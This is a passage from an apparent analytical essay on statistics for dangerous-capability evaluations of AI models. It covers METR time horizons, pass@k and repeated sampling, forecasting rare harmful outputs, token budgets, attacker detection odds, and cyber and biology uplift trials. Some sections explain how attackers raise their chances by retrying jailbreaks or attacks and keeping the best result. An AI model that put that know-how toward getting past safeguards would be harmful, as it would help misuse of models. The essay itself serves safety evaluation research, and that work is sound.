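Ord had warned about this in a footnote to the original proposal. Zhao proves that any METR curve with a slope b of 1 or less could come from tasks that all have constant hazards, if the hazards differ between tasks in the right way. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises, however steeply. In Zhao's model, the pooled curve shows only that c, the shape within a task, is at least b. A curve with b = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls (c = 0.8), stays constant (c = 1) or rises steeply (c = 2). More trials of new tasks would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve has this ambiguity. Hamilton's estimates have the same problem, since a Weibull fit with a shape of 0.6 shows only that c is at least 0.6.

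Repeated trials can narrow the possibilities. Zhao gives each task a difficulty Z, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task, so that the probability of success is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^c)

The probability of succeeding twice, pass^2, is p², which doubles the number inside the bracket. Making the task 2^(1/c) times as long also doubles that number, so pass^2 at the original length equals the ordinary success rate at the longer length. The longer task is twice as long if the hazard is constant, but only 1.4 times as long if c = 2.

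| Hazard within a task | Success rate at the 50% horizon | pass^2 at the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling (c = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (c = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (c = 2) | 50% | 43% |

These figures assume a pooled curve with b = 0.8. Closer agreement between trials points to a rising hazard because it means the tasks differ more. Larger differences between tasks flatten the pooled curve more, so the curve for each single task must be steeper to produce the same pooled curve.

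Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in either. For the newest models in the first release, the results pointed to a rising hazard. The 95% intervals for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes included only rising hazards, even when Zhao compared only trials from different batches. (Trials that start together may agree because of a shared technical fault, which would make the hazard appear to rise.) In the second release, three of the five models with enough data gave the same result. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, the intervals for all ten leading models included a constant hazard.

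The method depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Separate trials of a task must be independent, and the pooled curve must have METR's logistic shape. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short tasks as for long ones, and the choice of which tasks to repeat must not distort it. Zhao must also assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task, because METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a value of c above 1 could simply mean that difficulty for the model grows faster than the time humans need.

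The data therefore don't support Ord's later view that the hazard falls, and they only conditionally support the view that it rises. Zhao suggests running a model repeatedly on the first part of a task and then on longer versions of the same task. It would also help to record the step at which each failed trial went wrong, because pass/fail scores can't show whether failures cluster early or late.

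### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which the model's success rate, averaged over all tasks of that length, is 80%.

Suppose tasks of a certain length come in three equally common kinds, and a model succeeds in 99% of trials on the easy ones, 80% on the average ones and 17% on the hard ones. This length is the typical 80% horizon, because the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty. The marginal success rate, the average over all three kinds, is only 65%, because the easy tasks are just 19 points above 80% while the hard ones are 63 points below it. The marginal 80% horizon must therefore be shorter. At the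 50% level, the differences cancel out. With success rates of 95%, 50% and 5%, the typical and marginal rates are both 50%.

Zhao cites a reanalysis of METR's data that estimated a roughly tenfold gap between the typical and marginal 80% horizons. In that analysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. The gap was especially wide for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's own estimate of 15 minutes looked much closer to the typical figure.

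Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits each model's curve to all of its trials, including those on unusually hard tasks, so the differences between tasks already make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Barry had built a statistical model that explicitly averages over tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had exaggerated the differences between tasks by including tasks whose times were only estimated, because an error in the estimated time looks like unusual difficulty.

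This reply is persuasive about what METR measures. METR's curve pools trials on tasks of similar length without adjusting for difficulty, so its success rates are averages over those tasks. The reply also suggests that 0.8 minutes is too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The size of the gap remains uncertain because it depends on how much of the apparent difference between tasks is error in the human times. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how often a model will succeed at an unfamiliar task of a given length.

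### What a tester can conclude about one task

METR's repeated trials suggest that a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would solve many one-hour tasks nearly every time and many others hardly ever, so its chance of solving a particular one-hour task is often not 50%. A developer worried about a specific attack can use the horizon as a rough guide, but can only measure the model's success rate through repeated trials at that attack.

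A 50% success rate is also not the share of tasks that the model "can do", because some tasks have intermediate probabilities of success and the list of solved tasks can change with the token budget. The rate also depends on which tasks are in the collection. Suppose a tester drops 25 of the original 100 hacking tasks because the model failed them. If each task has the same outcome on every attempt, the success rate rises from 50% to 67% without any change in the model. If the model has an even chance at every task, its true success rate stays at 50%, though the old results for the remaining tasks would still show 67%.

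A mean graded score is just as ambiguous about single tasks, so testers using either measure need to publish the results and number of trials for each task. METR already runs about eight trials per task, so an evaluation of that kind could include pass^2 without running more trials.

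## Repeated attempts, and why trials are not a population of patients

A drug trial counts each patient's outcome once, and every patient who doesn't respond lowers the response rate. An attacker who uses an AI model has no reason to count that way, because nineteen failed attempts to break into a server don't keep the attacker out if the twentieth works.

The median therefore suits a drug dose better than a danger threshold. The ED50 is roughly the dose a typical patient needs, and experimenters can measure it with fairly few subjects. But a model that succeeds in far fewer than half of its trials can still be dangerous if someone can run it enough times and keep the best result.

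### From one attempt to many

AI researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has an independent 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. But a model could also average 5% by always solving 5 tasks in every 100 and never solving the other 95. Its pass@k would stay at 5% no matter how many attempts it made.

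The table also includes two cases between these extremes, where the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

| How the tasks differ | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All have a success rate of 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 11% have a rate below 1 in 1,000 (α = 0.5, β = 9.5) | 5% | 44% | 71% |
| 70% have a rate below 1 in 1,000 (α = 0.05, β = 0.95) | 5% | 17% | 23% |
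| The model always solves 5% and never solves the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A tester who puts the average success rate into the formula will overstate pass@k whenever success rates differ between tasks, because many of the extra attempts go to tasks that the model has already solved or will rarely solve.

It is safer to estimate pass@k for each task and then average. If C of N trials succeeded, the standard estimate, for any k up to N, is

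pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, the tester subtracts from one the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 trials, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain none, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The tester has to extrapolate if k is larger than the number of trials run.

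### What happens when models try thousands of times

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which made repeated sampling well known, ran an open model up to 250 times on each of a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them, but they fixed only about 30%.

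The gap was wider for weaker models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. If its success rate had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 86%. The Pythia models solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts each. Repeated attempts can make success likely on a task that a model rarely solves, but they may not help with a task beyond its ability.

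Brown and colleagues' curves also had a puzzling shape. On any single problem, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But averaged over many problems, the unsolved share usually fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, k^(−b), so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced this to the tasks with tiny success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every task had a success rate of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine attempts. With the even spread, the model tends to solve the easy tasks first, leaving increasingly hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues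 proved that a power law with exponent b appears at large k only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1).

They also explained an exception. When other researchers tried repeatedly to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, the success rate rose faster than any power law. The model answered every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average.

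Extrapolating pass@k to large k is hard because it depends on success rates too low for a small test to detect. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a beta distribution to the counts of successes and run most of the trials on the hardest problems. Their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which often predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000. Their method also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it does not cover an attacker who reads the error message and tries something else.

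Agents on long tasks seem to fall well between the two extremes. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and six failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

### Keeping the best result

Someone can keep the best of several results only if they can recognise it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, their best accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same increase in attempts.

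An attacker trying stolen passwords finds out at once which one works. Someone with 100 AI-written laboratory protocols, only one of which is sound, would have to test them or know enough to recognize the sound one. So pass@k is a realistic estimate of success for many hacking tasks, but closer to an upper limit for much of biology.

### Forecasting outcomes too rare to observe

A developer may serve billions of requests after testing a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast harmful behavior at deployment scale. They generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and calculated the probability that each query would make a Claude model give one particular harmful answer. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the risk came mainly from the few queries with the highest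 ones. They therefore tried to use the results from a small set of queries to predict the highest probability in a larger set.

Their method takes the ten highest probabilities in the small set, transforms each probability p into −log(−log p), and fits a straight line against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. On this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

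When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts of the maximum were that close. Some misses were very large, though, and the average error was about a factor of 50. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

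These figures are encouraging as a warning for developers but too poor to supply a number for a safety case. They also depend on later queries resembling the tested ones, which an adversary has good reason to prevent. The approach is also hard to transfer to agents, because a tester can compute the probability of a fixed sentence in a single pass through the model but has to run a network attack many times to estimate how likely an agent is to complete it.

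### One set of weights

Two hundred trials of a model all use the same weights, the numbers that training has fixed, so they don't sample separate subjects.

This matters when many attackers use the same model. Suppose 200 people each use it once to attack the same type of software flaw, and the average success rate for such flaws is 5%. The expected number of successes is 10, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the number will almost always be between 4 and 16. If the outcome depends only on whether the model has the skill for that particular flaw, there is a 95% chance of no successes and a 5% chance of 200. The expected number is still valid in that case, but it would be wrong to claim that 200 simultaneous successes are practically impossible.

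The analogy between trials and patients still partly holds. Success probability varies between prompts, as Jones and colleagues' queries show, so a tester who varies the prompts has something closer to a population. The people who write the prompts also differ.

### A user can raise the dose

Too much of a drug harms the patient, which limits the dose a doctor can give. Using more tokens mostly costs money, and whoever runs the model sets the budget.

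AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes, as an illustration, a model that succeeds in 5% of trials at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. In AISI's own tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% cyber time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

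An attacker can also split a large token budget into many short attempts. Fifty million tokens is enough for one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million each. In AISI's illustration, the long attempt succeeds 30% of the time and each short attempt 5%. If the short attempts are independent, at least one of the 25 succeeds 72% of the time. But if the model always solves 5% of tasks and never solves the rest in a short attempt, repeating short attempts still solves only 5%, and the long attempt is far better.

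Experiments suggest that the benefit of parallel attempts depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that they helped most on questions answered without tools and least where the model works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a code repository. A network attack is more like working in a repository. However, letting a model submit several answers within one trial raised scores on every benchmark where they studied it.

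It also helps to know why an attempt failed. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, separate wrong answers from attempts that ran out of tokens. One small model, given the same mathematics problem three times, answered correctly after 1,478 tokens, answered wrongly after 3,032, and was still calculating at the limit of 4,096. A larger budget might let the unfinished attempt succeed but would not change the wrong one. Their statistical model predicts pass@k at any budget up to the tested limit, but they checked it for at most ten attempts per question.

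### Failed attempts have a price

Cost does little to limit retries. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's "cost per success" divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt, this comes to $200 for a 5% success rate and $10,000 for 1 in 1,000. A criminal gang could afford even the larger sum for a valuable target.

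Detection can be a much stronger limit. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 5%, the chance of succeeding before an alarm is 84% if 1% of failures raise the alarm, 21% if 20% do, and 5% if all of them do. The formula assumes one target, but an attacker shut out by one company can try another, or practise beforehand on a private copy of the same software.

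Most tests leave this limit out. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added a defender to a different simulated network. Claude Opus 4.6 won in 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender, 4 hours 45 minutes against a smaller model, and 12 hours 9 minutes against another copy of itself. These are single runs, and an earlier run without a defender had only partial success after five hours, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

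### The tested model may not be the one in use

Unlike a drug's ED50, an AI model's success rate can change within a month as its developer releases new versions. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, and solved a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

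The change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower strengthens the case for real improvement. However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular version and date, and a developer that relies on it needs either a safety margin or a rule for retesting.

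### Which percentile to report

Toxicologists have long known that comparing two medians can make a drug look safer than it is. The therapeutic index is the median lethal dose divided by the median effective dose (LD50/ED50). A stricter measure, the margin of safety, uses the tails of the two dose-response curves. It compares the LD1, the dose that kills 1% of subjects, with the ED99, the dose that works in 99%, according to the science education publisher JoVE.

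Suppose three drugs all have an ED50 of 10 mg and an LD50 of 100 mg, but their curves differ in slope:

| Slope n of both curves | ED99 (mg) | LD1 (mg) | LD50/ED50 | LD1/ED99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 18 | 56 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 99 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

All three drugs have the same therapeutic index. But the dose of the third that works for nearly everyone would kill about half of the subjects.

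For an AI threshold, the useful percentile depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If the developer will tolerate a probability q of at least one success in k independent attempts, the highest acceptable success rate per attempt is 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k).

| Attempts | Rate per attempt for a 50% chance overall | Rate per attempt for a 5% chance overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
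| 20 | 3.4% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 0.005% |

A 50% threshold is appropriate when an attacker has only one try and the developer accepts even odds, but few of the cases that worry people are like this. A low percentile is more appropriate when attackers can retry easily and without detection. It should be applied to the specific dangerous task, because an average over many tasks can look reassuring even when an attacker can pick the one target on which the model does best.

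### The 5% time horizon

METR's horizon formula seems to offer a low percentile for free. At a success rate of 5%, 1/p − 1 is 19, and with a slope of b = 0.8 the result is

5% horizon = h × 19^(1/0.8) ≈ 40 × h

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 5% horizon of about 40 hours, or a full working week. Anyone who thinks of it as a "one-hour model" would badly underestimate what it might achieve with repeated attempts.

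The factor of 40 comes from the tail of a fitted curve. METR cautions that even its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters. METR (2026) says that the task collection it had used until then had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the curve at longer task lengths. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula would give a 5% horizon of about 480 hours.

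The result also depends on the type of curve. METR fitted logistic, Weibull and Cauchy curves to the results of Opus 4.6. The Cauchy curve approaches zero much more slowly than the others. If all three agree with the one-hour model's 50% and 80% horizons, they give these 5% horizons:

| Curve | 5% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Weibull | 9 hours |
| Logistic | 40 hours |
| Cauchy | 2,800 hours |

The slope is also uncertain. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* notes that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 10.64 times its 80% horizon. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.59 and a 5% horizon 150 times the 50% horizon, though the figures predate METR's correction of a method that had made its curves too shallow. METR later found that giving every model the same slope predicted held-out results best, so much of the apparent difference between models' slopes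 may be noise.

Even a correct 5% horizon would not determine pass@k, because the model might have a 5% chance of solving each 40-hour task or might reliably solve one in twenty of them. If the true success rate on a particular long task is 5%, a tester needs 59 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

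## Uplift trials, where the two measures can disagree

The pharmacological framework fits uplift trials better than it fits any other AI test, because the subjects are separate people, access to the AI model is randomly assigned, and each person either finishes the task or doesn't.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the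 internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was all-or-none, because a participant had to complete all three. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The one-sided P value was 0.759, meaning that if the AI made no difference, the AI group would get at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time.

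Each task had its own success rate too, and four of them had an intermediate milestone:

| Task | Success: AI | Success: internet | Milestone: AI | Milestone: internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 29% | 24% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 18% | 9% |

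None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the cell culture figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This was one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing.

The AI looks more helpful in the graded analysis. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to finishing it, and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22. In a statistical model, the probability that AI access helped people get further ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%, depending on the task.

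"Ahead at 21 of 22 steps" sounds stronger than those odds because the steps aren't separate pieces of evidence. Someone who never starts a task is missing from all its later steps, so a lead at the first step tends to persist. The steps come from only four tasks, all attempted by the same people. The count also depends on how finely the tasks are divided into steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, puts the AI group ahead at 16 of 17 steps.

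### Which analyses came after the data

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome and the milestones before the trial began. Before learning who was in which group, they also registered a detailed plan covering success at each task and the time people took. They describe the step analysis as exploratory and don't list it among the planned analyses.

The researchers added another analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This figure is based only on passes and fails, so it is not a graded result. For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The nine people who finished everything have little effect on the model's estimates compared with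 the hundreds of results on single tasks.

After the trial, but before anyone had compared the groups, Hong and colleagues also lowered one cut-off, the amount of virus required for success, by a factor of five to match what their own staff could achieve. They were still blind to the groups, so they couldn't have chosen the new level to favour either one.

The virus milestone shows how an intermediate measure can go wrong. It required more than 25% of the cells to take up the new DNA, while success depended on the amount of virus produced. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The step analysis used a 5% cut-off instead.

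### Why both results can be right

AI can help people get further through a task without helping anyone finish it, so the step counts can rise while the completion rate stays the same. Suppose 60 of 100 people without AI reach the second-to-last step, and 80 of 100 people with AI do. If the last step needs a manual skill that only ten people in each group have, and those ten would have got that far anyway, then 10% of each group finish.

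Something like this may have happened in DNA assembly, where the AI group led at every step except the last. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. A request counted as a step whether or not it was correct, so part of the AI group's lead on the graded score reflects greater activity.

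The statistical model behind the graded result also assumes that AI multiplies the odds of reaching every step of a task by the same factor. Under that assumption, an early lead extends to the final step, but in DNA assembly it did not.

The steps suggest that mid-2025 models modestly helped novices get further in trying to make a virus, but they don't show whether more novices would finish. The completion rates alone might suggest that the models were no help, but they are consistent with either no help or a benefit. Active Site notes that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", and the 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

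Time to success is a third way to compare the groups. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. If days in the study are the dose, these times are ED50s, and both come from a planned analysis. The other core tasks have no ED50 in days because most people never succeeded at them.

Tokens would be the more obvious dose, but participants chose how many to use, from almost none to 1.4 million. Those who used more per session were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the evidence is weak because people who are stuck may ask more questions.

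### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With those rates, 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of a significant result. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower, and a trial is much less sensitive when successes are rare.

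For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual two-sided 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 is the completion rate without AI and p2 the rate with it. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
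| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 5% | 25% | 47 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

When the starting success rate is low, the number of people needed per group to detect a doubling is about 23 divided by that rate, so halving the rate doubles the required trial size. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

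A trial with a graded outcome can need far fewer participants. A rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds of finishing by 2.1. If AI also multiplied the odds of reaching every earlier step by 2.1, and participants ended up fairly evenly spread over five levels, about 90 people in each group would be enough. This smaller sample again relies on the assumption that help with the early steps also makes people more likely to complete the last.

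Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would require about 77 people in each group, the same as in Hong and colleagues' trial. If the result is not significant, they recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits chosen beforehand, instead of reporting "no significant difference".

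Read that way, the 153-person trial is more informative than its P value suggests. The upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold increase in completion for people like these using those models. It doesn't rule out a doubling, so a developer who would worry about one learns little from the trial.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, take nearly the opposite view. They think people differ too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift trials. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein, five of them with OpenAI's o1. The result depends on what counts as success:

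| Cut-off | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Even the widest of these gaps would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike.

Their most useful proposal is to split the work into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Everyone then provides evidence about the last segment, whereas in a continuous task only the few who reach it do. But success on each segment doesn't show whether one person could complete them all in sequence.

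### Trials that count critical errors

Most other uplift trials are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found an uplift trial in the reports of only one of seven developers, Anthropic. That trial had 8 to 10 people in each group.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model's release, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The mean was 4.3 failures for the 12 people who used Mythos Preview and 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

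The graded result suggests a clear improvement between models, but the success rate is zero for both. Zero successes out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%.

Anthropic set the threshold for this trial at a group mean below 1.8 critical failures. If each of the 18 possible failures occurred independently in 10% of protocols, the mean would be 1.8 and about 15% of protocols would have no failures. But the mean would also cross the threshold if twelve protocols had one failure each, even though none of them would work. If eleven protocols had five failures each and one had none, the mean would be about 4.6, far above the threshold.

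In a second trial in the same card, ten people drew up plans for a biological catastrophe. The threshold was a single plan that graders judged both credible and substantially improved by the model, and no plan met that standard. This threshold fits the danger better, but the chance of reaching it depends heavily on the number of participants. If 5% of such people could produce a plan of that kind, a group of ten would include at least one of them only 40% of the time.

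Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar trial with five teams of three. The teams reported moderate to high benefit from the model at most stages, yet every plan had critical gaps. Each team counts as one subject, so the 15 people provide only five results, and zero successes out of five is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

Such trials are hard to compare even when all of them report a ratio, because the ratio depends on whether the researcher counts errors or correct points. In the Mythos Preview trial, users made 35% fewer critical errors than users of Opus 4.6, or equivalently got 20% more of the 18 points right. This is a problem for the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, performance with AI divided by performance without it, which they regard as comparable between tasks because it has no units.

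The ratio is also infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible, but in a small trial it may just be due to chance. With ten controls and a true success rate of 5%, there is a 60% probability that none succeeds.

Ratios for computer-based work have been much larger than the one from the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, and Scale Labs reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. However, only ten people did the multiple-choice and written tasks, so even with thousands of answers, we would learn little about how people differ.

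*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an AISI result in which AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol by 4.7. The success rate itself would rise by a smaller factor, from 5% to 20%, for example, or from 50% to 82%. CSIS also points out that writing a protocol is not the same as carrying it out. Hong and colleagues tested the latter.

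### Where users stop resembling patients

Unlike a drug trial, which recruits people with the disease or at least people similar to those who will take the drug, an uplift trial can't recruit people who want to build a weapon. Random assignment makes the trial's two groups similar to each other, but not to the people of concern. Hong and colleagues' volunteers were mostly undergraduates. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test whose general average is 100, and volunteers who scored 15 points higher had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture.

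Those people choose themselves, and it isn't obvious which way that changes the result. They may be more determined than paid volunteers and able to continue for years. They may also be less capable, and they would have to find their own laboratory and materials, which the trial provided. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest allowing for persistence by making the AI group at least as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people. This is only a rule of thumb, because if 1% of people would succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including one of them.

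A user's skill may change the AI's effect as well as the starting rate. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, while others carry them forward. A ratio measured in novices may therefore not apply to trained biologists. CSIS recommends separate comparisons for novices, experts, organisations and states.

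Attackers can also divide the work, whereas patients don't usually pool their responses. Suppose each of three tasks is within the reach of 20% of people, independently. One person working alone has a 0.8% chance of being able to do all three, and there is a 4% chance that at least one of five people working separately can. If the five form a team and give each task to someone who can do it, the team has a 30% chance of completing all three. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, which would narrow this gap. Still, for a team, success rates on single tasks may matter more than the share of individuals who completed everything. A successful team could also pass on its method, so later users would not need the same skill.

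The number of people who will try is unknown, and AI may change it. Everyone in an uplift trial has already agreed to take part, so the completion rate doesn't measure whether AI encourages more people to try. If AI left the success rate at 5% but raised the number of people trying from 20 to 40, the expected number of successes would double from one to two, yet even a perfect trial would find no uplift. More people in the AI group started the tasks, which is a small hint that this could happen.

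Finally, a single success may be enough to cause a disaster. If 50 people try independently and each has a 5% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 92%, and doubling each person's chance raises it only to 99.5%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, doubling it raises the overall probability from about 5% to nearly 10%. AI help therefore increases the overall risk most, proportionally, when success is rare, which is also when an uplift trial needs the most people to detect the effect.

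## Whether partial progress gives warning of complete success

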